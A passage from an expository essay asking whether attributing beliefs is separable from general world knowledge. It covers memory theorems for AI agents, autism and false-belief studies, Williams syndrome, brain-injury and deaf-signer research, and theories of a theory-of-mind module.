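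Between these cases, the result depends on how common these tasks are. If bets about Alice make up 1% of all the agent's bets, forgetting what she saw in every case adds only about 0.0044 to its average regret. An agent allowed an average regret of 0.05 could easily stay within that limit despite the forgetting. At that level of regret, the theorem rules out complete forgetting only once bets about Alice exceed about 11% of the total. As the allowed regret approaches zero, the theorem rules it out even when such bets are very rare.

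The same reasoning extends from bets to actions. Suppose the agent must hand Alice a parcel but has time to wait on only one street. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that if two hidden situations look identical but require different actions, an agent that performs nearly optimally in both must have a different distribution of memory states in each. They assume that any nearly optimal agent will often reach the point where the situations look the same, and that the wrong action there is clearly worse.

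Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small simulated maze, where a corridor leads to a fork and the agent's goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In one version of the maze, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The agent isn't told which version it is in and has to find out by trying. An agent without memory reached its goal 19% of the time, while ordinary agents with some memory reached it 75% to 88% of the time. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the version from each agent's internal activity at the fork. The classifier did no better than chance when the agents first arrived. Once they had tried an arm and come back, its accuracy was between 97% and 100% for the agents with memory, and still 50% for the agent without.

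The hidden fact in this experiment is how a pair of controls works, and the theorem applies to it just as it does to what Alice saw. That makes the case for memory more general, but it also means the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to treat beliefs differently from other hidden facts.

Whether an agent needs to remember what others saw therefore depends on its tasks. *EnactToM* (2026) is a benchmark designed to require this kind of memory. It places several agents in a shared 3D environment where information is private and communication is limited. They succeed only if they act on what the others know. In one example, one agent puts a bowl on a table, another must confirm that it is there, and a third must verify that the second knows it is there.

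Theory of mind may not be an advantage in every setting, even in games with other players. In *Theory of Mind and Optimistic Beliefs Emerge in a Sequential Dilemma*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2026) modelled a population in which some strategies used theory of mind and others didn't. The theory-of-mind strategies came to prevail provided that the agents had limited rationality and were uncertain about higher future gains.

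### Does the memory have to be a belief?

The theorem requires the agent to distinguish two histories, but not to represent the difference in any particular way. Its memory might record that Alice thinks the truck is on Elm Avenue, or only that she was absent when it moved. The second record amounts to a behaviour rule, which is all the agent needs when it has only one kind of bet to place.

Suppose an agent's memory records only the distinctions that matter for its confident bets. Nayebi proves that if regret can be made vanishingly small, any two such memories must group histories in the same way, although they may label the groups differently.

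Suppose all the bets concern Alice's movements. The agent should bet the same way whether she saw the truck on Juniper Lane or Bob texted her that it was there, so a memory that held only what the bets require would not distinguish the two histories. It would in effect have one variable for where Alice thinks the truck is, which is close to Whiten's criterion for mind-reading. This too is an inference, and it depends on a narrow set of bets. If the agent also had to predict whether Alice would thank Bob for his text, it would need to remember which history had occurred.

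More seriously, Nayebi assumes economy rather than deriving it from good performance. An agent with a separate rule for every pairing of cue and action could still have no regret. The argument from economy in the previous section therefore needs a further reason to think that learning favours compact memories.

Simple bets also don't reveal how confident the agent is. An agent that gives Alice a 60% chance of going to Elm Avenue will bet the same way as one that gives her a 95% chance. Nayebi proves that no set of even-odds bets can generally recover the agent's probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. To recover them, an experimenter has to offer the agent choices between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different known chances of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.001, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most about 0.07.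 So an agent whose tasks require it to weigh how likely Alice is to be mistaken must hold more detailed information than one that only has to choose a street.

### Blocks of tasks and separate parts

One of Nayebi's corollaries seems to bear directly on separability. It concerns what Nayebi calls informational modularity, and it assumes that an agent's tests divide into blocks that don't overlap, each with some positive share of the total. Within each block, there must also be tests that can separate histories with the same last observation, by calling for confident bets in opposite directions. If block i has share pᵢ, and the agent's average regret over pairs of histories is δ̄, then

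merging in block i ≤ 2δ̄ / (pᵢ · c)

Here "merging" is the probability that a randomly drawn pair of histories calls for opposite bets on a randomly drawn test from the block, and that the agent's memory can't tell the two histories apart. The constant c is the smallest value of 4m/(1 + 2m) among the tests that separate the histories, where m is a test's margin. If all of those margins are at least 0.4, c is at least 0.889.

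Suppose that 10% of an agent's tests are social, 90% are physical, and its average regret is 0.01. Merging is then at most 22.5% in the social block and 2.5% in the physical block. If only 1% of tests are social, the limit for the social block rises to 225%, which rules out nothing. As regret falls towards zero, merging has to disappear from both blocks, so the agent can't make up for ignorance about people by doing very well on the physical tests.

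Social and physical tests can meet the corollary's assumptions fairly easily. Alice's two histories separate the social tests. For the physical block, a covered pan could have come off the stove a minute or an hour ago. It looks the same in both cases, but an agent that remembers which can confidently predict whether touching it will hurt. The blocks don't overlap as long as each test goes into only one. Some tests are hard to place, such as whether a stone that Alice may throw will land in the pond, but an experimenter could put these in a third block.

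The assumptions are easy to meet because they concern only the tests, not the information needed to pass them. The truck's location matters for predicting Bob's fuel use, and its earlier location matters for predicting Alice's search. The corollary allows this overlap because it requires only that the memory as a whole contain enough information for each block. A single store that mixes the information together could satisfy it as well as two separate stores.

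"Modularity" in this sense is therefore much weaker than architectural separability, and weaker still than the idea of a module partly closed off from the rest of the mind. Han and colleagues disabled neurons in language models and found some modular organisation, but Nayebi's corollary would hold equally well for a model without such organisation.

### Why the theorems leave removal open

These theorems bear on the informational sense of separability. If an agent's success depends on what Alice believes, it must hold information that distinguishes her possible beliefs, at least when its tasks test this often enough. The theorems don't show where the agent keeps this information, whether it uses the same storage for photographs and out-of-date signs, or whether someone could remove the information without doing other damage.

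This leaves a lot undecided, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent has to predict both where the truck is and where Alice will look for it. Each could be either of the two streets, and Alice is right exactly half the time, so knowing one location doesn't help to predict the other. The agent can store what it needs as two items in at least three ways, because any two of these facts determine the third: where the truck is, where Alice will look, and whether she is right.

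| Items in memory | If the first item is erased | If the second item is erased |
|---|---|---|
| Truck's street; street where Alice thinks it is | Can still predict Alice only | Can still predict the truck only |
| Truck's street; whether Alice is right | Can predict neither | Can still predict the truck only |
| Street where Alice thinks it is; whether she is right | Can predict neither | Can still predict Alice only |

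With both items intact, all three agents make the same predictions and have no regret. Their memories draw the same distinctions under different labels, so Nayebi's theorems don't distinguish between them. But the agents differ in what they lose when an item is erased. The agent that stores the two streets shows a clean dissociation, because erasing either one removes one ability and leaves the other intact. If the agent stores the truck's street and whether Alice is right, erasing the second item removes only its ability to predict her, but erasing the first removes both abilities. If it stores Alice's belief and whether she is right, erasing her belief also destroys its knowledge of where the truck is.

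## Do people who struggle with beliefs still understand the rest of the world?

An experimenter can erase one item from an artificial agent's memory and see which predictions fail. Nobody can do this to a person, so psychologists study people who already struggle to work out what others believe. Some have had this difficulty since childhood, and others acquired it through a stroke or a brain infection. Belief attribution would be separable in learning if the first group learned to predict everything else normally, and separable by removal if the second group kept all their other abilities.

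### Autism and the Sally-Anne test

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, gave a false-belief task to 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 typically developing preschoolers. In the task, a doll called Sally leaves a marble in her basket, and while she is away a second doll, Anne, moves it to a box.

The autistic children were almost 12 years old on average, with the vocabulary of a typical child of about five and a half. The children with Down's syndrome had the vocabulary of a typical three-year-old, so general learning difficulties should have held them back more. Yet 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome (86%) passed both trials, as did 23 of the 27 preschoolers (85%), compared with only 4 of the 20 autistic children (20%).

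All 61 children correctly answered the control questions about where the marble had been and where it was now. On the second trial the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, and the 16 autistic children who failed all pointed there, not to the box they had chosen on the first trial. They had followed the marble accurately but used its real location to predict where Sally would look. Baron-Cohen and colleagues explained this as an inability to represent mental states, an idea later known as "mind-blindness".

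The control questions show only that these children knew where the marble had been and where it was now. A fairer comparison would test understanding of another kind of representation that had gone out of date, as Zaitchik's photograph task does. She found that typical preschoolers were no better with photographs than with beliefs. In one of her experiments, 26 four-year-olds answered 94% of the belief questions correctly but only 72% of the photograph questions. This suggested that young children have trouble with representations in general rather than with minds in particular.

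In *Does the autistic-child have a metarepresentational deficit*, Leekam and Perner (1991) found that autistic children passed the photograph task but failed the belief task, while typical three- and four-year-olds found the two equally difficult. Charman and Baron-Cohen's *Understanding drawings and beliefs* (1992) replaced the photograph with a drawing. Compared with typical four-year-olds and people with learning disabilities, autistic participants did as well on the drawing task but significantly worse on false beliefs. Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss also compared beliefs with non-mental representations in 1992. In *Dissociating intuitive physics from intuitive psychology*, Kamps, Julian and colleagues (2017) list that study among those in which autistic people struggled with beliefs but not with comparable photographs, models or maps.

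Typical preschoolers found beliefs no harder than photographs, so these results didn't look like the effect of limited mental resources, which would impair the harder task first. In *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, Saxe (2006) therefore called the autism studies the clearest evidence so far that some mental processes deal only with minds.

Photographs are only a small part of the rest of the world, so tests of physical understanding bear more directly on general prediction. In *Studies of Theory of Mind*, Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues tested how well children with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis that clinicians then gave to some autistic people with fluent speech, understood minds and physics. According to Kamps and colleagues, the children had trouble reading mental states from photographs of eyes but not answering multiple-choice questions about physics. Autistic people have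 also matched or outperformed comparison groups on other physical tasks. These results are good evidence that someone can find minds difficult and still predict objects well, although reading an expression isn't the same as attributing a belief.

### A fairer match than the photograph

The photograph results are convincing only if the two tasks are well matched. Arora and colleagues questioned the match because an old photograph isn't false. *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2007) describes two experiments that cast further doubt on it.

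A child who hears "In this photograph, where is the marble?" may think the question is about where the real marble is now. In 1998 Virginia Slaughter tried to make the question clearer by pointing to the face-down photograph as she asked it, and typical three- and four-year-olds did significantly better with photographs than with beliefs. So photographs may be easier than beliefs for everyone who understands the question, and a weakness in one shared ability could still explain the autistic children's results.

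In 1999 James Russell and colleagues made the photograph task harder. They suspected that a picture of an object is more vivid than an invisible belief, and that this would help children set aside what they know about the present. So they photographed an empty scene and added an object afterwards. Autistic children did no better on this version than on the belief task, although they still did well on the standard photograph task.

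Age may have played a part too. An autistic 12-year-old and a typical five-year-old can have the same vocabulary, but the 12-year-old has had seven more years to learn how photographs work. Matching children by verbal ability doesn't remove this advantage.

Slaughter also found that children's scores on the two tasks were uncorrelated, and that training on one didn't help with the other. We would expect this if people use a separate mental process to reason about beliefs. But we would also expect it if children could solve the photograph task just by remembering the earlier scene, which would make it a poor control for the belief task.

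The false-sign task, in which a sign misrepresents a van's location by still pointing to where it used to be, avoids several of these problems. Leekam (2016), in *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, reports that typical children's scores on this task correlated strongly with their false-belief scores, even after controlling for age and photograph scores. Training on either task could also improve performance on the other. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True Belief Control Tasks Difficult?* (2022) found a correlation of 0.46 between the sign and belief tasks and no significant difference in their difficulty. At that correlation, the two scores share only about a fifth of their variation, so the tasks could still differ substantially. But scores based on a few questions are noisy, and noise lowers correlations.

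The first study of this kind with autistic children, as Leekam describes it, used a false signal instead of a sign. The autistic ten-year-olds did as badly on the signal task as on the belief task. Both tasks involved complicated language, so poor language skills could have caused both failures. Iao and colleagues therefore designed a version that needed almost no language.

The child first learns that an electric arrow turns towards whichever of two identical boxes contains an object. An experimenter then hides an object without letting the child see which box it is in. The arrow turns behind a screen and switches off, the experimenter swaps the boxes, and the child gets a brief look at the arrow. Because the arrow turned before the swap, the object must be in the box it isn't pointing to. In the matching belief task, a woman sees which box contains the object, leaves while someone swaps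 the boxes, and returns to mark the box where she thinks it is. The child should choose the other box.

Leekam reports that autistic children with verbal ages of 4 to 10 failed both tasks, as did typical children aged three to five. Typical children aged five to seven usually passed both. The autistic children did well on separate tests of memory and of holding back an obvious response, so these demands don't explain their failure. She concludes that they have difficulty with both mental and non-mental representations.

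The sign experiments weaken the case that autistic children learn about the world normally except for beliefs. Their difficulty seems to extend to anything that misrepresents the present, which is a broader problem than mind-blindness but much narrower than poor understanding of the world. A defender of mind-blindness could reply that a child who couldn't think about what people mean might fail with signs too, since a signpost means something only because people use it to tell others things. This is plausible for an ordinary signpost but less so for the electric arrow, because the child learns what it indicates by seeing where it points and where the object turns up.

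### How mind-blindness now stands

Four of the 20 autistic children in the original study passed the false-belief test, so difficulty with false beliefs isn't universal in autism. In *The autistic child's theory of mind* (1989), Baron-Cohen took autistic children who could attribute simple beliefs and tested whether they could work out what one person thinks another person believes. They did much worse than typical children and children with Down's syndrome. He suggested that autism might involve a specific delay in development, which is a weaker claim than saying the ability is missing.

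Language complicates these results further. Nirit Bauminger and a co-author noted that most of the studies showing widespread failure had tested autistic children who also had intellectual disabilities, while other studies linked success to verbal ability. More advanced tests can demand even more language. Gernsbacher and Yergeau's *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (2019) describes the Strange Stories task, in which people listen to a story where someone lies, jokes or uses a metaphor, and must explain aloud why the character said it. Someone could understand the character's reasons but explain them poorly.

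Tests that track gaze don't require spoken answers. Leekam describes experiments by Atsushi Senju and colleagues in which an actor watches a puppet put a ball in a box, then turns away when a phone rings. The puppet takes the ball away while she isn't looking. Typical two-year-olds looked towards the place where she should expect to find it, but autistic children and adults showed no preference. One proposed explanation is that the phone distracted participants, and the typical children looked where they themselves had last seen the ball. Later researchers also failed to reproduce the result in typical toddlers, so it adds little to the case for mind-blindness.

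The psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher and the autistic scholar Melanie Yergeau go further than these objections to single tests. In their review, they argue that several original findings failed to replicate, and that the evidence doesn't show that autistic people are uniquely or universally impaired on theory-of-mind tests. They also report that scores on different tests aren't related to each other and don't account for autistic traits, social interaction or empathy. If so, failing one test is little evidence that someone would fail another, and it is doubtful that theory of mind is a single ability that a person could lack.

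The dispute has sharpened since then. In *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, LaCroix (2023) says that the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind is false and that the research behind it is pseudoscience. A reply, *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?*, argues that LaCroix ignores many meta-analyses, which pool results across studies, and that these agree that autistic people have more difficulty with theory of mind on average. Durham University's *Autistic people are not mind blind* (2026) describes two alternatives to mind-blindness. One attributes failures of communication to a mismatch between people who think differently, so neither side is solely at fault. The other starts from differences in attention and interest.

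Autistic people may have more difficulty with beliefs on average even if many of them have no difficulty, so both sides could be right about much of this. The claim that autistic people in general lack a theory of mind looks wrong. The meta-analyses better support a difference between group averages, but that difference could come from language, attention or unfamiliar social situations rather than from trouble representing beliefs. It therefore isn't good evidence that the mind has a separable part for beliefs.

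### Williams syndrome

If understanding objects and understanding people are separable, some people should have trouble understanding objects but not people, the reverse of what researchers attributed to autism. Kamps and colleagues looked for this pattern in Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition in which people typically have a moderate intellectual disability, severe problems with spatial tasks and a strong interest in other people.

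They tested 16 adults with the syndrome and matched each one with a typical child who had similar verbal and non-verbal test scores. The adults averaged 24 years old and the matched children nearly nine. The researchers also tested 16 typical four-year-olds.

In the physics task, participants watched a six-second video of an unstable tower of blocks and judged which of two ways it would fall. In the psychology task, they watched a child playing with Lego and judged whether the child was alone or had a friend just out of view. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on either task. The averages below are approximate because they come from the midpoints of the confidence intervals that Kamps and colleagues published.

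| Participants | Falling towers | Unseen friend |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with Williams syndrome | 58% | 75% |
| Matched children, nearly nine on average | 80% | 73% |
| Typical four-year-olds | 59% | 57% |

Fourteen of the 16 adults did worse at predicting towers than at judging whether someone had an unseen friend with them, whereas 12 of the 16 matched children did better with the towers. So the adults' trouble with the towers isn't explained by that test being harder for everyone. They did no better than four-year-olds on the towers, but as well as children of nearly nine on the unseen friend.

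Misunderstanding the instructions is unlikely to explain the result. The adults were right on 84% of the easiest towers, and the contrast between the tasks remained among the eight adults who got all of those right. Spatial difficulties are harder to rule out. Kamps and colleagues argue that people with Williams syndrome perceive arrangements of objects about as well as matched children do, and that predicting a fall also requires considering weight and gravity. But people with the syndrome have severe difficulty planning how to assemble blocks, and imagining how blocks will fall may draw on some of the same abilities.

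A more serious limitation for our question is that the psychology task doesn't test beliefs. A participant could tell from the child's glances and pauses that the friend was there, without considering what the child believes. However, Kamps and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with Williams syndrome did about as well as matched controls on theory-of-mind tests.

Kamps and colleagues call the combination of autism and Williams syndrome an effective double dissociation. But the evidence comes from different studies with different tests, and the autism results they rely on include the disputed photograph comparisons. A stronger case would require giving both groups the same two tests and finding that each group does better than the other on one of them.

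Still, the results are reasonable evidence that people can learn to interpret social behaviour much better than they learn to predict falling objects. Genes may limit how well people with Williams syndrome can learn about objects. Kamps and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people with the syndrome may be less interested in objects and so get less practice.

The results don't refute the claim that belief attribution depends on a world model, because someone who can't tell which way a tower will fall can still remember that Sally left her marble in the basket. Kamps and colleagues mention that people with Williams syndrome have trouble with spatial memory and with tracking several moving objects at once. But the standard false-belief task involves only one object and two places, so a fairly poor memory for locations would be enough.

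### Losing the ability after a brain injury

Autism and Williams syndrome affect development from the start, so neither can show what happens when an adult loses the ability to attribute beliefs. Apperly and colleagues tested 11 adults who had brain damage from strokes, infections or lack of oxygen at least three years earlier. They used videos of the two-box belief task that Iao and colleagues later gave to children. In this task, a woman who missed the swap marks the wrong box.

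They also made a matching photograph version. The woman photographs the open boxes, a man swaps them, and he then shows the photograph. The participant uses it to work out where the object is now, so the photograph is misleading in the same way as the woman's marker. The participant never knows the object's location in advance and doesn't have to say anything.

Each patient completed 12 trials of each kind, and needed at least 10 correct answers to count as doing better than chance. Four patients passed both tasks and the other seven failed both. If success on the two tasks were unrelated, there would be only a 1 in 330 chance of the same four patients passing both. So the tasks almost certainly share some requirement that the seven patients couldn't meet.

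Three of those seven, known as PF, DB and RH, had damage around the left temporo-parietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain above the ear. In the belief experiment they made no mistakes on the control trials. One kind required them to remember that the boxes had moved, and another to choose a different box from the one the woman had marked. They did nearly as well on the photograph controls, with one or two errors each on the memory trials. So they could follow moving objects and reject a wrong clue, but couldn't cope with beliefs or photographs that had become misleading. PF also made no errors on 12 questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

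Apperly and colleagues consider several explanations. The patients may have lost some general reasoning capacity that these tasks require more of than the control tasks do. Or they may have lost a specialised process that handles all kinds of representations, which could have begun as a process for beliefs and later come to handle photographs too. The damage could also have affected two neighbouring processes, one for beliefs and one for photographs, but then it would be a coincidence that all three patients lost both.

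The two tasks may have something simpler in common. The woman's marker and the photograph both appear after the swap but carry information from before it. A participant could pass either task by realising that the clue is out of date and reversing it, without thinking about what the woman believes. The memory trials don't test this, because their clue appears before the swap. The patients may therefore have struggled to work out which moment a piece of information describes.

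The experiment also shows how losing the ability to attribute beliefs could harm predictions about objects. The box's contents are a physical fact, but the participant's only evidence about them comes from a woman who is mistaken. Anyone who trusts her marker will look in the wrong box. A person who couldn't allow for other people's mistakes would still predict well from what they saw themselves, but would get ordinary facts wrong whenever they relied on outdated testimony.

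Another patient, WBA, shows that someone can fail a standard false-belief task and still be able to work out what other people believe. He was one of the four who passed both tasks, and he had damage to the front and side of the right half of his brain. *Domain-specificity and theory of mind* (Apperly, Samson and Humphreys, 2005) reports that he did no better than chance when he already knew where the object was. He also had trouble setting aside his own desires, feelings and visual point of view. He apparently struggled to ignore what he knew himself, which the standard task requires in addition to working out beliefs.

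The autistic children who pointed to Sally's marble could have had the same problem, since they too knew where it was. But that problem can't fully explain autistic children's difficulty, because many also failed the two-box task, in which they had no such knowledge to ignore.

*Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage to the left posterior temporoparietal junction* (2016) tested two patients, IM and KV, on four belief-attribution tasks. They did clearly worse than healthy participants only on the two tasks that relied heavily on tracking a belief without prompting. On one of these, neither patient answered any of the 12 false-belief trials correctly. Both did well on control trials throughout. The patients could therefore still attribute beliefs in some circumstances, but often failed to do so on their own initiative. An experimenter who used only one task could have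 concluded that the ability was intact or that it was gone, depending on the task.

### When language is missing

Many of the patients in these studies had aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, which raises the question of whether people need language to think about beliefs. Apperly and colleagues tested 11 patients in 2007. Two of the seven with aphasia passed the belief task, as did two of the four without it. So aphasia doesn't always prevent people from attributing beliefs, and patients without aphasia can fail too.

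Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a more extreme case in 2000. Their patient had such severe aphasia that he could neither produce nor understand grammatical sentences, yet he could still reason about causes and false beliefs. In a 2005 review, Apperly and colleagues treated cases like this as strong evidence that belief reasoning in adults doesn't depend on grammar. They added that we don't know what happens when people lose their knowledge of word meanings. Because the patient kept both kinds of reasoning, his case doesn't show that people can lose belief reasoning while keeping causal reasoning.

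An adult who can reason about beliefs without grammar may still have needed language to learn about them. Apperly, Samson and Humphreys (2009), in *Studies of adults can inform accounts of theory of mind development*, draw this distinction to explain why children's language and theory of mind improve together. Deaf children help to test this idea, because those born to hearing parents who don't sign often have little early access to language. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (2017) reports that these children reliably pass false-photograph tasks but struggle with false beliefs.

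Like autistic children, these deaf children passed on photographs and failed on beliefs. But researchers have no reason to think the deaf children were born without some part of the mind that handles beliefs, and they had missed years of conversation. So this pattern doesn't by itself show damage to a dedicated part. The photograph test may also have been easier for both groups, so the deaf children's results are only moderate evidence that people can learn about other representations before they learn about beliefs.

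The effect of missing language can last into adulthood. A new sign language emerged in Nicaragua after schools brought deaf children together in the late 1970s and 1980s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied adults who had learned an early form of it as children. These adults used few signs for mental states and failed a false-belief task that required little language, even though they had lived among other people for decades. Over the next two years, those whose language developed also improved at understanding false beliefs.

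This is stronger evidence than a comparison between groups at one time, because language and belief understanding changed together in the same people. It doesn't show which aspect of language helped. A sign for "think" might make beliefs easier to represent, or richer conversation might give people more examples of others being wrong. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* studied deaf adults who had never learned a conventional language and communicated through gestures of their own. Watching other people interact wasn't enough to teach them about false beliefs.

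| Group | Impaired | Spared | How well the tasks match | Sense of separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic children, tested with photographs or drawings | False beliefs, on average | Outdated photographs and drawings | Poorly, since these pictures are not false and may be easier | In learning, but the evidence is weak |
| Autistic children, tested with signs | False beliefs and false signs | Memory and holding back an obvious response | Well, especially in the version with little language | Evidence against learning about beliefs separately from other misrepresentations |
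| Adults with Williams syndrome | Predicting how towers fall | Judging whether a child has company | Loosely, and neither task tests beliefs | In learning, for social and physical understanding |
| PF, DB and RH, with left temporo-parietal damage | False beliefs and misleading photographs | Following moved objects and rejecting a wrong clue | Closely | By removal from basic object tracking, but not from photographs |
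| WBA, with right frontal and temporal damage | False beliefs when he knows the truth | False beliefs when he doesn't | Fairly closely | By removal, between inferring a belief and ignoring one's own knowledge |
| Varley and Siegal's patient with severe aphasia | Grammar | Reasoning about beliefs and causes | Not a matched comparison | By removal of grammar, not of belief attribution |
| Deaf people with late or limited access to language | False beliefs | Outdated photographs, in late-signing children | Poorly, for the same reasons as in autism | In learning |

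## Does the human mind have dedicated machinery for beliefs?

The brain-injured patients who failed the two-box belief task also failed the matching photograph task, which counts against the idea that one part of the brain deals only with beliefs. But a dedicated part might matter most in early childhood, when it gets children to start noticing beliefs. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether such a part exists. Their theories also differ on what else a person would lose along with it.

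### What makes something a module

The philosopher Jerry Fodor framed this debate in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). His examples of modules were systems for seeing and understanding speech, and he listed nine features that modules tend to have. A system counts as a module if it has most of these features to an appreciable degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains them roughly as follows.

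| Feature | What it means | Does belief attribution have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It deals with a narrow subject | Disputed, since the subject could be beliefs or misrepresentations of every kind |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whether or not its owner wants it to | Partly: people can't help seeing some moving shapes as agents, but may not track beliefs without a reason |
| Limited central accessibility | Its intermediate steps are hidden from consciousness | Partly, though people can often explain their answer ("she didn't see it leave") |
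| Fast processing | It takes half a second or less | In simple cases |
| Informational encapsulation | It can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind | Not in adults |
| Shallow outputs | Its results are cheap to compute and fairly general | Doubtful, since a belief can be about anything |
| Fixed neural architecture | It runs on brain tissue of its own | Brain imaging gives some support |
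| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can disable it and spare the rest | No clean case |
| Characteristic development | It appears on a similar schedule in everyone | Roughly, but much later in some deaf people |

Fodor thought encapsulation was more or less essential to a module. His standard example is a visual illusion in which two lines of equal length still look unequal after you have measured them. Adults don't attribute beliefs in this way. If you learn that Alice is short-sighted, or that she never trusts what Bob tells her, you change your mind about where she thinks the truck is. Almost any fact could matter, so the mature ability isn't a module in Fodor's strict sense.

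Defenders of a module therefore make a weaker claim. Scholl and Leslie (1999), in *Modularity, Development and 'Theory of Mind'*, say only that theory of mind has "a specific innate basis", a core that supplies the concepts of belief, desire and pretence. Other parts of the mind can then use these concepts in any way. *Modularity in cognition* (2006) drops encapsulation as a requirement and treats anything specialised for a particular function as a module.

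None of these definitions implies that someone could lose a module and keep all their other abilities intact. Encapsulation limits the information a system takes in, but any number of other systems might use its output. People seem to use belief attribution to work out what speakers mean and whose advice to trust, so losing even a sharply bounded belief module would make them worse at both.

### Leslie's mechanism

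The best-developed proposal for a dedicated mechanism comes from the psychologist Alan Leslie. Leslie, Friedman and German (2004), in *Core mechanisms in 'theory of mind'*, compare it with colour vision. A child's visual system represents colours without her having to work out a theory of what colour is, and she can then learn which things are red. In the same way, they argue, a "theory-of-mind mechanism" starts to represent believing, wanting and pretending during the second year of life, and draws the child's attention to them.

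These representations always have the same four parts. If a mother holds a banana to her ear and talks into it, the child represents an agent (the mother), an attitude (pretending), the object of that attitude (the banana) and a content ("it is a telephone"). Leslie (2000) points out that if only the attitude changes, from pretending to believing, the child represents the mother as falsely believing that the banana is a telephone.

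If toddlers can already represent beliefs, three-year-olds must fail the Sally-Anne test for some other reason. Leslie and his co-authors attribute the failure to a second component, the selection processor. Most everyday beliefs are true, so a child's best first guess is that Sally believes what the child believes. To answer correctly, the child has to suppress that guess and choose the alternative, based on where Sally last saw the marble. Young children are bad at suppressing it. Leslie, German and Polizzi (2005) regard only the first component as modular, and allow the selection processor to use knowledge from elsewhere.

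They tested this with a harder story. Sally wants to put a piece of fish under a box, but not the box with a sick kitten under it. While she is away, the kitten moves from the first box to the second. Sally still thinks the kitten is under the first box, so she will put the fish under the second, where the kitten now is. Only about 35% of the four- and five-year-olds who could pass the ordinary test predicted this. According to the theory, the child now has two things to suppress, one because Sally is mistaken and another because she wants to avoid the kitten.

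Leslie and colleagues considered two ways the suppressions might combine. They might happen at the same time and cancel out, so that the child's attention stays on the kitten's real location. Or they might happen in sequence, so that the child's attention moves first to the box where Sally thinks the kitten is, then away from it. Both give the right answer when there are two boxes. With a third, empty box, Sally could sensibly go to either that box or the one with the kitten. Children should choose the box with the kitten if the suppressions cancel out, and the third box if they happen in sequence, because by then the child has suppressed both of the others. Among six-year-olds who could pass the two-box version, 93% chose the box with the kitten and 7% chose the third box. Adults tended to choose the third box.

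This impressive prediction is hard to explain if children simply acquire a better understanding of belief at age four. But it is evidence about how children choose between possible answers, not about where those answers come from. Leslie and colleagues leave open whether the selection processor serves only theory of mind or is the general ability to hold back an obvious response. If it is the general ability, children could produce the same results without a dedicated mechanism for beliefs.

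The theory predicts two patterns of impairment. Someone who lost the selection processor could still attribute beliefs when they didn't know the truth themselves, but would fail when they knew it. The patient WBA showed this pattern. Someone who lost the theory-of-mind mechanism should have trouble with beliefs, desires and pretence together, while still understanding photographs, signs and falling objects. None of the brain-injured patients in the previous section showed the second pattern. The age at which the impairment began would also matter, because on Leslie's account a child whose mechanism develops poorly misses years of social learning that someone injured as an adult has already had.

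### Could general abilities do the same work?

Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman hold that children learn about minds the way scientists learn about the world, a view called the theory-theory. A young child starts with a simple theory that people go after what they want and know what is there. She keeps seeing people make mistakes that this theory can't explain, and by about four she has replaced it with one in which people act according to how they represent things. In 2006 Noah Goodman and colleagues showed that this change could be rational. Their statistical learner initially favoured the simpler theory, in which beliefs always match the facts, and switched to the more complex one after enough evidence of people being wrong.

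Leslie and colleagues object that children constantly see the effects of electrons and Newton's laws without discovering either, and that beliefs are just as abstract. Scholl and Leslie add that scientists agree only after long argument, whereas children reach the same theory of mind without debating it. Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff reply that learners who start from the same theory and see the same evidence should reach the same conclusions. The comparison with electrons also leaves out conversation, since adults talk to children about what people think but hardly ever about electrons. The deaf adults in Nicaragua who lacked signs for mental states did badly on false-belief tests until their language developed.

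If the theory-theory is right, anyone who lost the ability to *learn* about beliefs would also lose the ability to learn about much else. But an adult might still lose only what they had already learned about beliefs, if the brain stores that knowledge in one place.

Simulation theorists, including the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, think people need much less theory. To predict what Alice will do, you imagine having seen what she saw, run your own decision-making on that pretend input, and expect her to do what you would have done. On this view, most of the machinery is your own capacity to decide, so you couldn't lose it and remain a capable agent. You might lose only the ability to feed it pretend inputs, but then you would probably also struggle to plan for situations that haven't happened yet.

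Simulation doesn't easily explain some of children's mistakes. In an experiment Ted Ruffman reported in 1996, children knew that a hidden bead was green, while another person knew only that it came from a dish of red and green beads. Children tended to say that she would think it was red. Anyone who imagined being in her position would realise that she could only guess. The children seem to have applied a crude rule that people who haven't seen something get it wrong. Adults may nevertheless simulate some of the time.

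Josef Perner, who helped to invent the false-belief task, thinks that children acquire a general understanding of representation at about four, including the fact that a representation can be wrong. Cohen, Sasaki and German (2015) point out that Perner, like Leslie, is proposing a specialised ability, and that the two disagree about how much it covers. Perner's view predicts that damage to this ability will impair reasoning about both beliefs and misleading signs, but spare memory and reasoning about physics. His view fits the experiments with signs and electric arrows better than Leslie's does, and also fits the results from the three patients with damage near the left temporo-parietal junction.

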